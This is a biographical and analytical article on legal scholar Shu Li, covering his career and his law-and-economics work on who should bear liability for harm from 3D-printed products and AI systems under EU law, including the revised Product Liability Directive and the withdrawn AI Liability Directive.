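# Shu Li: career and work on liability for harm caused by AI

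## Education, research posts and collaborators

Shu Li is a legal scholar who studies the harm that new technologies cause and who should pay for it. He is an assistant professor in law and technology at Erasmus School of Law, the law faculty of Erasmus University Rotterdam in the Netherlands. Since 2022 he has written mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and the law of the European Union (EU). His work is largely about how the law should decide who bears the loss when an AI system injures a patient or turns down a job applicant for no good reason. It may be the person harmed, the company that built the system, the company that runs it, or an insurer. In an interview for the university's website, *In conversation with Shu Li*, he called harm his core interest and asked how AI may cause it and how the law may help identify and address it.

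Harm caused by AI is often hard to identify. Li pointed out in the interview that insurers can cover cars because they have data and clear risk profiles. When an algorithm marks someone as a high-risk applicant and nobody can explain why, it is much less clear what that person has lost or how to put a figure on it.

The rules at issue belong mainly to tort law, the part of private law that decides when someone who harms another person must compensate them, even without a contract between them. Under negligence (also called fault-based liability), someone who causes harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, they pay even if they took enough care. Economists also consider activity level, which is how much or how often someone does a risky thing, rather than how carefully they do it. A firm with delivery robots takes care by fitting good brakes, and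 its activity level is the number of trips the robots make.

Li trained in law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect behaviour and the total cost of accidents, precautions and risk. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) compares rules by the social welfare they produce, which depends on how well they deter accidents and spread the risk of those that still happen. The paper leaves distribution aside. This is a substantial omission, because a rule can pass the welfare test while some victims go uncompensated. Li has since turned towards the protection of vulnerable people, which efficiency alone does not settle.

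### Studies in China and the doctorate

Li studied at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, where he took a law degree (2008–2012) and a master's in intellectual property law (2012–2015). The dates come from the CV in his doctoral thesis, *The Quest for Product Safety in the Context of 3D Printing* (2021). The CV also lists an internship at the Supreme Court of China in 2011 and a teaching assistantship at his university in 2014–2015.

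In 2015 Li entered the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, a joint programme of the universities of Bologna, Hamburg and Rotterdam, with a China Scholarship Council scholarship that ran until 2019. A lawyer, he studied a good deal of economics there, taking courses in game theory, experimental and behavioural law and economics, statistics and regression analysis, and a course on the economics of tort law with Luigi Franzoni of Bologna.

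In 2016, he spoke at an Oxford conference on intellectual property policy about 3D printing and the legal rules on innovation, a topic close to his master's degree. By 2018 he was speaking about compensation for damage caused by printed objects, and in 2019 he spoke about shifting the risk of that damage to others, at a Milan seminar for law and economics scholars and insurance economists. His work on AI later made the same move from liability to insurance.

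Accounts differ on when Li lived in Bologna and Hamburg. According to the Erasmus interview, he spent a year on exchange in both cities after his Chinese degrees and, it seems, before his doctorate, and first encountered European data protection law there. But in his thesis, Li lists courses in Bologna in 2016 and 2017 and a seminar talk in Hamburg in June 2017, all as part of the doctorate. The programme still requires a first-year stay in the same two cities, according to a later job advertisement from Erasmus School of Law, *PhD position in the area of Law and Technology, EDLE programme (4,5-year)*. He may have gone twice, but more likely the interview misdates the doctoral year.

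Li's CV dates his doctorate to 2015–2020, and he defended the thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam on 12 February 2021. Klaus Heine and Michael Faure, who both hold chairs in law and economics there, supervised it. The thesis is about who should be responsible for an unsafe 3D-printed object when one person designs the digital file and another prints it. Before the defence, Li published three articles from the research: one on product safety with Heine in 2019, and two in 2020, one on insurability with Faure and one on product liability with Louis Visscher. In the thesis acknowledgements, he recalls Visscher's advice on a seminar paper in 2018 that the final text need not include every step the author took to reach a conclusion. In 2020 he was also a trainee in the Amsterdam office of Greenberg Traurig, the only law firm on his CV.

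### The Helsinki project

That CV already listed AI as a research interest, alongside 3D printing and robotics. AI became Li's main subject at the University of Helsinki, where he was a postdoctoral researcher in the Legal Tech Lab, a research group in the law faculty. He worked there on *How to Regulate AI-Related Damages Liability in the EU?*, a project led by Katri Havu, then an assistant professor. The Academy of Finland, a state research funder, paid for it. According to the university, the grant was €480,000 and the project ran from 1 December 2019 to 31 August 2024.

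The project covered personal injury, damaged property and economic loss. The cases included a smart thermostat that burns down a house and a robot that makes a mistake in surgery. Havu's group worked at a "micro" and a "macro" level. At the micro level, they looked for rules on who should be responsible for which harm and under what conditions. At the macro level, they asked who should make those rules and by what method, since the EU and its member states both legislate on liability. The two levels are hard to separate in practice, because a sensible rule is much less useful to a firm that sells one AI product across the EU if every country adopts its own version. The European Commission had given this as a reason for not leaving the matter to the member states.

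Havu did not think AI called for a wholly new law of liability, because she thought much of the existing law could apply quite well. In an interview with the University of Helsinki at the start of the project, she complained that researchers, officials and politicians were quick to overreact, as though all existing liability law were useless for AI. She worried about unpredictability, since courts might handle similar cases differently, which could leave victims unprotected and make companies reluctant to put AI products on the market.

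Li was one of three postdoctoral researchers on the team, with Marta Cantero Gamito and Béatrice Schütte, alongside a project manager and four doctoral students. His publications are the best guide to what he contributed, and they suggest that he brought the economics. He, Faure and Havu applied the economic theory of accidents to the project's micro-level question in their 2022 article. In the same year Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, took up the proposal to make insurance mandatory, and Li thanked the Academy of Finland for its funding in the author's note. The project had wanted this kind of background. In a notice for a 36-month postdoctoral post, which the University of Ljubljana passed on to its own readers, the Helsinki faculty counted an interest in law and economics as an asset. (Whether Li filled that particular post is another matter;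 the notice does not settle it.)

When the project closed, *Regulating Liability for AI-Induced Harm* (Havu, Saleev and colleagues, 2024) presented the findings. Li is not one of its six authors. The paper discusses whether existing laws are adequate and how hard it would be to put a common European framework in place, and it stresses that damages are a limited remedy for harm from AI. Li had come to a similar view of tort law in a blog post for the project, at least for harm that is neither bodily nor financial.

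His exact dates in Helsinki are uncertain. The CV in his thesis describes him as a PhD candidate and lists no Finnish post. The earliest dated record of him in Helsinki is his insurance article with Faure, from 13 May 2022, so he probably started in 2021 or early 2022. He was still there that autumn, when he wrote the blog post *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* in response to two directives the Commission had proposed in September 2022. By then he was also an associated fellow of the Jean Monnet Centre of Digital Governance at Erasmus in Rotterdam.

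### The post in Rotterdam

Li returned to Rotterdam as an assistant professor some time between autumn 2022 and May 2023. On 24 May 2023 he sat on a panel after Erasmus University Rotterdam's screening of *Coded Bias*, a film about facial recognition software that fails on dark-skinned faces. The organisers asked him how the law can combat biased AI systems and who can be held accountable for them. He was then assistant professor of law and artificial intelligence; his current university profile gives his title as assistant professor of law and technology.

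For 2026, Li's university lists him as teaching the master's courses Computers and Law and Platform Regulation & Digital Governance, plus several courses in research and writing. He and his colleague Larisa Munteanu have also spoken about the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms, at the European Commission's office in The Hague, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Erasmus Center of Law and Digitalization*. In the Erasmus interview, Li described teaching as a direct way to influence business, because his students will go on to advise companies and shape policy. He also said that students from the EU often find social scoring (the rating of people by their conduct) unacceptable, while students from elsewhere may not. He sees no single correct view and said his job is to explain the legal and social context.

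He supervises doctoral research in the programme from which he graduated. One of his students, Huabing Li, studies how digitalisation will reshape the courts and is also supervised by Roee Sarel in Hamburg and Franziska Weber in Rotterdam, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *H (Huabing) Li*. In 2026 Shu Li, Huabing Li and Zi Wang presented a study of how Chinese courts treat harm from the misuse of personal information. Erasmus School of Law also advertised another doctoral post under Shu Li's supervision, to start in October 2025. The preferred topics were AI regulation, fundamental rights, the concept and remedy of harm in the digital age, and digital vulnerability, which are close to his own interests.

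Li has recently spent much of his time on legal commentaries, reference works in which scholars explain a statute provision by provision. He is contributing to two, both with authors from across Europe. One covers the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets safety and other duties for AI systems according to their risk. The other covers the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), the EU law on compensation for harm from defective products. His part of the AI Act commentary took nearly a year, and he told the interviewer that he loves the detail because he can learn so much from the words legislators choose.

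His profile lists a Catalyst Grant from 2022. The university also links several of his papers to a national programme on digitalisation, work and prosperity. The programme funds 36 assistant professors at Erasmus until the end of 2028, but the link does not establish that he is one of them.

City University of Hong Kong's repository lists Li's book chapter *Proportionality in the proposed artificial intelligence liability directive* (2024) and labels it "externally published". The listing is not evidence that he had a job in Hong Kong, and his Erasmus profile includes courses and publications from 2026. The Shu Li whom Lancaster University lists as a PhD student in law is a different person.

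### Co-authors

Faure is Li's most frequent co-author. He is professor of comparative law at Maastricht University and of law and economics in Rotterdam. Before he and Li took up these problems for AI, he had written on the economics of product liability, liability for unknown risks and how to respond when liability is uninsurable. They have written at least five articles together. The first was the 2020 paper on insurability and 3D printing, followed in 2022 by one on liability rules, written with Havu, and one on compulsory insurance, with Faure as first author. In 2025 they published *The insurability of AI-related risks* and a French journal article on whether the EU needs an AI Liability Directive (AILD). The Commission proposed the AILD in 2022 to ease proof in fault-based claims over AI, but later withdrew it.

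Heine works on law and digital technology more broadly. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What role should law play in a world increasingly shaped by digital technologies?*, he is a co-director of the Erasmus Center of Law and Digitalization. He also helped to organise the Jean Monnet centre where Li was a fellow. His first article with Li, *What Shall We Do with the Drunken Sailor?* (2019), deals with product safety after 3D printing. Their second, published in 2026, proposes understanding digital vulnerability by starting from harm.

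Havu works on damages liability and EU private law, and the 2022 article on liability rules is her only publication with Li. Schütte, his fellow postdoc in Helsinki, has a doctorate in law from Aarhus and a background in tort, comparative and private international law, as well as a side interest in maritime law, according to her biography at PYMNTS, a business news site. She spent two weeks at Erasmus School of Law in June 2023. In April 2024 she and Li published *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a critique of the AILD in which they argue that the directive might never live up to its name.

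In the thesis, Li thanked Pierpaolo Marano, a scholar of insurance law, for comments on draft chapters. In 2026 they published an article on how the AI Act fits with the rules that already govern insurers. It is about insurers' own use of AI, unlike the papers with Faure, which consider insurers as possible providers of cover for harm caused by AI.

Li's solo work has a different emphasis. It includes a comment on a European court ruling about data protection damages, *Compensation for non-material damage under Article 82 GDPR* (2023), a 2025 article on privacy harm, and pieces on who counts as a producer and what counts as a product. These are mostly close readings of legal texts, and they often return to the question of what the law recognises as harm. Since his doctorate, he has written nearly all his work on insurance and on the most efficient liability rule with others, usually Faure.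 One exception is a 2025 chapter on automated advisers in the sale of insurance.

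## Who should be liable: from 3D printing to AI systems

Li works out who should pay for an accident with a model that law and economics scholars developed in the 1970s. Care costs money and so do accidents, and the best liability rule leads people to keep the sum of the two as low as possible. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and L the loss when one happens, the sum to minimise is

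x + p(x)L

In his thesis, Li writes D instead of L and adds the cost of making the product. He calls the total the product's full price.

An example with invented numbers, not Li's own, shows how the model works. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of causing a bystander a loss of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. If the user spends 40 on care, the chance falls to 4% and the expected harm to 40. Care is worth taking because it lowers the total expected cost from 100 to 80. Both liability rules lead the user to take it. Under negligence, she pays 40 for care and owes no damages, but without care she faces expected damages of 100. Under strict liability, her expected cost is 80 with care and 100 without.

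The choice of rule affects whether she uses the machine at all. Suppose she gains 60 from each use. Under negligence she keeps using it, because she bears only 40 and the bystander bears the other 40, so each use leaves society 20 worse off. Under strict liability she would bear the full 80, so she stops. A user who gained 90 would continue under either rule, and should, because the gain exceeds 80.

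Economists use the term "residual risk" for the harm that remains when everyone has been careful. Whoever bears it has a reason to engage in the risky activity less often. But victims also choose how much to expose themselves to danger, and no liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentive to limit their activity. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore depends largely on whose activity it is more important to restrain. Li also considers who can best absorb a loss or spread it over many people.

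### 3D printing and the missing "most suitable party"

In ordinary mass production, these considerations favour strict liability for the manufacturer. It designs the product, knows about risks that buyers and courts cannot see, and can spread losses over all its customers through the price. Buyers who underestimate a product's danger will buy too much of it, but a manufacturer that must pay for accidents adds their expected cost to the price, so buyers do not need to know the risk.

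Li asked whether this reasoning carries over to 3D printing, while some EU countries were stretching strict liability to cover digital files and products supplied as part of a service. His answer depends on how people organise production. When one firm both designs and prints the object, little has changed and strict liability may still work. The situation is different under what Li calls the separation model, where a consumer gets the digital design from one party and takes it to another for printing.

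Li and Visscher (2020), in *Product liability in the context of 3D printing*, give two examples. In the first, a consumer downloads a design from an open-source website and has a professional company print it. The company has more expertise, but the amateur designer may know more about the file's safety. In the second, the consumer buys a good design from a certified professional and has an amateur print it on a basic desktop printer. If the designer were strictly liable, he would have to charge for the risk of bad printing, which he cannot observe. He could only charge everyone for the average risk, so customers who chose good printers would pay for those who chose bad ones. The consumer also contributes to the risk by choosing the designer and the printer.

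Li argues that the "most suitable party" should bear the residual risk. *Stellingen behorende bij het profschrift van Shu Li*, the list of propositions that accompanies the thesis, defines this as the party who can reduce accidents most cheaply, judge the product's full price accurately and spread the risk. In the separation model, nobody clearly meets all three conditions. Many designers and printers are individuals or small firms that can absorb a loss no better than the consumer can and may struggle to get insurance. Li therefore opposes extending strict liability to them.

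If the designer and printer have both been careful and neither is strictly liable, the victim bears the loss. Li can defend that result when the victim is the consumer, who organised the production and could insure against her own losses. It is much harder to defend when the object injures a passer-by, a problem that is easy to miss because the thesis mostly treats the consumer as the victim.

Heine and Li (2019), in *What Shall we do with the Drunken Sailor?*, had already explained why product liability is a poor deterrent for 3D printing. Mass production needs factories, brands and long chains of contracts, which help a victim find out who made a defective product, but 3D printing needs none of these. They give the example of a hobbyist who prints spare parts for his espresso machine and sells a few online, where they make other people's machines explode. It is doubtful whether product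 liability law covers him. Even if it did, he probably could not pay the victims, and he has no research department that could respond to the threat of a lawsuit by making the parts safer.

Li's views on contracts took longer to settle. In 2019 he and Heine thought that contracts could do little to improve safety, because people download designs anonymously from platforms that accept no responsibility. A year later, Li and Visscher wanted to rely heavily on contract law. In the thesis, Li says that contracts can work when a customer commissions a design or a print from a professional and can negotiate the terms, but that they work badly on open-source sites and online marketplaces, where hardly anyone negotiates.

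For those cases he recommends platform governance and information rules, which require sellers to tell buyers what they need to know about a product's risks. Li wants lawmakers to use information rules widely but to reserve mandatory safety standards and approval before sale for the most dangerous sectors. Such standards and approvals are expensive to run and can hold back innovation. His examples of products that should need approval before sale are medical devices and food.

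Platforms can set entry requirements, enforce codes of conduct and publish ratings. Li and Visscher give the example of 3D Hubs, a marketplace for printing services that began to change its role in 2017. It used software to check customers' designs for risks and turned away printers who did not meet its requirements, such as certification. Li saw a weakness in relying on platforms to do this, because a strict platform may lose its designers and printers to a less strict rival. He therefore looked to EU rules that make platforms liable under certain conditions and require them to be transparent. His case for platform governance still depends on liability law, applied to the platforms themselves.

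### Developers and operators of AI

Nineteen months after Li defended his thesis, he, Faure and Havu published an article proposing strict liability for the developers of AI systems. This seems to be the opposite of the thesis's conclusion.

Li and colleagues start from the premise that AI systems are "not fully autonomous", now or in the foreseeable future. People still build these systems, maintain them and decide how to use them, so the law can reduce accidents by giving those people the right incentives. The researchers reject making the AI system itself a legal person that could owe compensation, because it would have no money to pay with and because doing so ignores the people who oversee the system. Contracts will not solve the problem either, since a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no contract with anyone who built or ran it.

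The case for strict liability for developers closely resembles the case for manufacturers. A developer knows things about its algorithm that outsiders cannot easily obtain or understand, and it may be the only one able to judge the algorithm's risks accurately. It can therefore prevent design-related accidents more cheaply than the victim. It also often has substantial assets. A court that checked only whether the developer had been careful would miss many of the decisions that matter, but strict liability gives the developer a reason to get those right too.

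The three authors limit this liability to risks that a developer could predict given the state of scientific knowledge. They argue that liability for unpredictable risks would prevent few accidents and discourage a lot of useful work. But they also describe AI as a "black box" whose opacity may create more unknown risks. The harder a system is to understand, the more of its harm may fall outside the developer's liability, leaving victims to bear it.

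Operators need different treatment because the word covers two kinds of party. A frontend operator decides when and how to use the system, as the person in a self-driving car does. A backend operator provides continuing services the system relies on, such as data, cloud computing or satellite navigation. Li, Faure and Havu would make backend operators strictly liable whatever the AI system does, because their services can make the whole system fail and their work is so closely tied to the developer's that a different rule would be odd.

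Frontend operators would normally be liable only for negligence, because most uses of AI are not especially dangerous and strict liability would discourage useful ones without much gain in safety. The authors make an exception where the operator both has substantial control over the system and could cause significant harm by misbehaving. If a dangerous system leaves its user almost no decisions to make, holding the user liable for accidents does little to make it safer.

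### The European proposals

Li, Faure and Havu used this scheme to assess the 2019 report of the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, and an October 2020 resolution of the European Parliament. The resolution proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for other operators. The three scholars welcomed the distinction by risk but thought Parliament had not worked it out properly.

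Their main objection is that both documents focus on finding one operator to hold responsible. The expert group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk, while Parliament would have divided liability between operators according to their degree of control. Li and colleagues argue that frontend and backend operators control different things. If a navigation service sends a car the wrong way, only the service can fix the fault, however much control the person in the car has. Both operators need an incentive to prevent the accidents that they can control.

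Parliament was also inconsistent about backend operators. One part of the resolution makes their liability depend on whether the system is high-risk, while another treats them as producers, who would be strictly liable in every case. The three authors prefer the second approach, but they warn that product liability is not strict in the economic sense, because the victim must still prove the product was defective. If victims often fail to prove this, backend operators will not pay the full cost of the accidents they cause.

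The law has traditionally kept strict liability for a few very dangerous things, such as nuclear power plants and hazardous chemicals. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act listed many more kinds of AI system as "high-risk". If lawmakers used that list to assign strict liability, it would apply very broadly to frontend operators. Li, Faure and Havu would rather decide sector by sector, using evidence about how much control these operators actually have.

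They also disagreed with the expert group about defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. EU product liability law let producers avoid liability for such defects unless a member state had excluded this defence, and the expert group wanted to abolish the defence for AI. They thought abolishing it would do little to prevent accidents, and that the only good reason to do so would be that developers can spread losses better than victims. They suggested that policymakers develop separate ways of compensating people for such harm.

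### The same test, with one change

In most respects, Li's 2022 article applies the test from his thesis to different facts, again asking who can prevent the accident, who understands the risk and who can bear the loss. An amateur who uploads a design for a spanner is poorly placed at least to bear the loss, while a company that develops self-driving software is well placed on all three counts. This difference is enough to explain why Li opposes strict liability for the amateur but supports it for the company.

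But Li's reasoning did change on one point. In the thesis, he rejected strict liability partly because no single party was most suitable to bear it. In the 2022 article, he and his co-authors say that there need not be a single appropriate party, and that everyone who influences the risk should have a reason to reduce it. If that is right, it weakens the thesis's argument, because the law could hold the designer of a 3D-printed object strictly liable for a bad design and whoever printed it strictly liable for bad printing, without deciding which is more suitable. Li would still have good practical objections, though narrower than his original one, since victims may not be able to tell which part failed and hobbyists may not be able to pay.

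AI development can also resemble the separation model more than the article suggests. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download and modify may know as little about what later users do with it as the designer knows about the amateur's printer. Some of these developers are individuals without much money. By Li's test, the case for making them strictly liable is weaker than for a large company that runs its own system.

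### AI agents

The premise that AI is not fully autonomous looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2022. AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves, can now act for long periods with little supervision. Li, Faure and Havu's conclusion still holds because people decide whether to release an agent, what it may access, how many copies to run and how autonomous it is. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models this last decision by letting the manufacturer choose how many situations the AI can handle without a human. Liability rules may therefore affect how autonomous AI systems become, whereas Li, Faure and Havu take the level of automation as given.

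The 2022 article argues that as automation increases, frontend operators have fewer decisions to make, so a heavy burden of liability on them would do less to prevent accidents. It adds that they should still be liable for failing to maintain or update the system, and that the driver of a self-driving car "will never be a mere passenger".

This works well for care but less well for activity level. A company may fully control how often an agent runs, even if it has little control over what the agent does from minute to minute. In the example at the start of this section, a careful user paid 40 under negligence, gained 60 and left society 20 worse off. If a company runs an agent a thousand times on those terms, society loses 20,000 and the company owes nothing.

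Strict liability for the developer could correct this through the price. A developer that must pay the expected harm of 40 per run will add 40 to its charge for each run, and the company will stop. But this works only if the developer is liable, and under the article's scheme it is not liable for unpredictable harm. The developer must also be able to tell risky customers from safe ones. Otherwise it will charge them all for the average risk, like the designer who cannot see who will print his file. Agents therefore strengthen the case for holding developers strictly liable and weaken the case for holding the companies that use them liable only for negligence. The exception for dangerous systems could cover some of these companies, if courts count the decision to run an agent as a form of control.

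Negligence also requires the victim to show what someone did wrong, which may be difficult when an AI agent has chosen its own steps. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that American courts let the victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if an AI model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect.

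### When a person makes the final decision

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, reach nearly the opposite result to the 2022 scheme. They study AI that only gives advice, such as a system that tells a doctor whether a patient has cancer. The manufacturer sets the AI's accuracy and price. The doctor decides whether to buy it, and then how much effort to put into her own judgement, for instance about whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment. A wrong decision harms a third party, and the law divides the loss between doctor and manufacturer.

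If the doctor knows how accurate the AI is, the best rule makes her bear the whole loss. She then thinks as hard as she should. She will also pay more for a more accurate AI, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve accuracy even though it owes the victim nothing.

The result changes if the doctor trusts the AI too much. She then puts too little effort into her own judgement, and the manufacturer can exploit her mistake by making the AI less or more accurate than is best for society. Moving part of the liability to the manufacturer can help, but not always, because it also gives the doctor less reason to think for herself.

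In the 2022 version of *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana found that negligence generally gives the best outcome where courts can use it. That would support the rule Li, Faure and Havu propose for most frontend operators. In the 2025 version, however, they exclude negligence because nobody can observe how hard the user thought. For example, a court would struggle to establish whether a doctor paid attention to a scan, even though it can find out whether she opened it.

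The model does not refute the case for strict developer liability. Each user in it buys at most one prediction, so it cannot show whether a liability rule changes how often people use AI, and that effect is one of Li's main reasons for strict liability. The model also covers only AI advice, so it applies little to agents that act on their own.

It does expose a difficulty with negligence for frontend operators. Li and Visscher had argued that negligence gives manufacturers no reason to take precautions that a court cannot see, and counted this in favour of strict liability. A court cannot see how much attention a doctor pays either, so the same reasoning supports making her strictly liable even when the AI is not especially dangerous. The 2022 article does not address this directly. It comes closest when it advises setting the liability of frontend operators sector by sector, which would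 let lawmakers treat a doctor who relies on a diagnosis differently from a passenger in a self-driving car.

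## What European law compensates and what it leaves out

A liability rule determines who pays for a loss, but courts apply it only to losses that the law recognises. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because an automated system gives her a low credit score that nobody at the bank can explain. She borrows the money elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs her an extra €900, and the episode distresses her. Li gave credit scoring as an example of AI-related harm in his interview with Erasmus School of Law.

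### Harm and damage

In his 2022 blog post, Li separates risk, harm and damage. Risk is a disadvantage that other people may suffer, and harm is one that someone has already suffered. Harm is material if it has an objective economic value, like a medical bill, and non-material if it does not, like anxiety. Damage is harm that the law recognises and a court will order someone to compensate. European countries have mostly decided for themselves which harms qualify. Li thinks victims should be able to get compensation for all harm, though not always through tort law, since contracts, insurance and no-fault schemes can also provide it.

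Tort law often excludes both kinds of loss the woman suffered. Lawyers call the €900 "pure economic loss" because it does not result from an injury or damage to her property. Li notes that many countries do not compensate such loss in tort. The woman's distress is non-material harm, and national rules on that differ considerably.

The AI Act does not fill this gap. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and places duties on the companies that supply and use them. It enforces those duties through checks, supervision and penalties, but does not compensate people who are refused credit. Li is concerned that the EU regulates AI's risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, without ensuring a remedy when harm occurs.

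### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised PLD, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so courts will apply the two side by side for years. Member states must have national legislation implementing the revised PLD in force by 9 December 2026. They may not give victims more or less protection than it provides, unless it allows them to.

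Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which is the biggest change for AI. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, and neither is a service. However, a digital service that a product needs to work counts as a component. The recitals give the example of traffic data for a navigation system. The supplier of that data is the kind of backend operator that Li, Faure and Havu wanted to treat as a producer. Li wrote about the boundaries of what counts as a product in a 2026 chapter, *The Definition of Product*.

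On 3D printing, the EU did what Li had opposed in his thesis. The revised PLD treats the digital file for a printed object as a product, so a designer who supplies a defective file commercially is liable without fault, though amateurs who share designs outside any commercial activity are not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially, which protects many developers who publish AI models for others to modify. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

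Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it is also liable as one. In a 2025 note on the *Ford Italia* case (C-157/23), Li asks whether widening this category is a risky trade-off for consumer protection.

The victim must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim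 only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These provisions partly address the concern of Li, Faure and Havu that victims would often fail to prove a defect. As the three had advised, the EU also kept the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, though member states may restrict it. For software that the manufacturer can update after sale, the defence now applies only if the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer could issue updates. Previously, the defect only had to be undiscoverable on the day of sale.

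The directive compensates only some kinds of damage, so it does not help the woman who was refused a loan. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of private data. A victim who suffers one of these can also claim for resulting non-material losses, such as pain, if national law allows. Pure economic loss, discrimination and infringements of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

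If the refusal caused a psychological condition that a doctor diagnosed, she would have a recognised kind of damage. She would then have to show that the scoring system was unsafe, and it is not obvious that an unfair score makes it so. Li saw the same difficulty in the 2022 draft for people rejected by a recruitment system because of discriminatory data.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

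People and companies could have used the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (AILD, 2022) in claims against anyone whose fault led an AI system to cause damage, as long as national law recognised that type of damage. The directive would have changed how victims prove such claims without creating new kinds of claim.

A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the claimant showed that her claim was plausible. The AI Act requires these systems to keep logs, but a victim cannot necessarily see them. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care in question.

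The court could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused her loss. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

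If the logs had shown that the provider breached the AI Act by training the scoring system on data that poorly represented people like the applicant, the court could have presumed that the data produced her low score. She would still have had to prove that the score led to the refusal and that national law compensates her kind of loss. In a country that does not compensate pure economic loss in tort, she could have won on every question of evidence and still not recovered the €900.

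The result would also have depended on how the bank made its decision. The AILD was not meant to cover damage from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. If a loan officer had looked at the score and then refused her, she could not have used the directive to challenge the officer's judgement. The rationale was that a human decision involves no black box, which is doubtful because a court may find it just as hard to find out how seriously the officer considered the score. Obidzinski and Oytana raise the same problem about doctors.

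### Li and Schütte's criticism

Li and Schütte call the AILD a liability framework "in the name only", because it dealt with procedure and left fault, causation and damage to national law. In some countries, breaching a duty of care is enough to establish fault. Others may also require the defendant to be personally blameworthy. The AILD would have treated the breach as fault only for the purpose of presuming causation, so claimants in those countries would still have had to prove personal blameworthiness.

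They also doubted that the disclosure rules would work. If the woman sued the bank but the software company held the logs, she would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the bank. If the company then refused to hand over the logs, the AILD gave her no further way to obtain them. The rules were also circular, because a claimant had to show that an AI system had caused her damage before she could get the evidence that might show it.

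Even where each country draws the line between contract and tort would have mattered. In France, someone who has a contract with the defendant generally cannot sue in tort over the same matter, while in Germany she can choose either claim. The difference could affect an existing customer whose credit the bank cuts, though probably not a new loan applicant.

Some of these limits came from the principle of proportionality, under which EU measures should go no further than their purpose requires. Li's 2024 chapter is about how the principle applies to both directives. In their article, he and Schütte write that the Commission considered the rebuttable presumption the most proportionate option, preferring it to making defendants disprove causation in every case. They warn against extending disclosure to systems that are not high-risk, because fear of lawsuits would lead providers of those systems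 to keep logs that the AI Act does not require.

The Commission planned to ease the burden of proof first, through the AILD, and to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance later. Li and Schütte's criticism therefore does more damage to hopes of a common European liability law than to this modest proposal. A patient injured by an AI system might have benefited a good deal from access to the system's logs, because every member state recognises that kind of loss.

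But Li and Schütte did not expect the second stage to go well either. EU countries disagree about which activities deserve strict liability, and their attitudes to non-material damage differ for cultural and economic reasons. The AI Act could build on existing European product safety rules, but tort law had no similar shared rules to build on. They concluded that the AILD would not soon provide the effective remedy that the AI Act needed.

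### Why the Commission proposed it and then withdrew it

In 2022, the Commission mainly argued that without EU action, national laws would diverge and businesses would face 27 liability regimes, which small firms would find hardest to handle. In a 2020 survey of European companies, 43% of those that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the one they named most often. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

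The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw its AI liability proposal. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, following a Commission meeting on 16 July. The official reason was that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree. The Commission said it would consider whether to present a new proposal or take another approach.

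Parliament was divided over the proposal. Its legal affairs committee was still working on it, but in May 2025 the committee on the internal market and consumer protection called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

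Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AILD would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The Commission had argued the opposite in 2022. Her point has some force, because the AILD would have let member states adopt rules stricter than its minimum. But withdrawing it leaves the existing differences between national rules in place. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) objected that the decision deprived victims of protection and businesses of legal certainty. The think tank wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

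### Does the EU need common rules?

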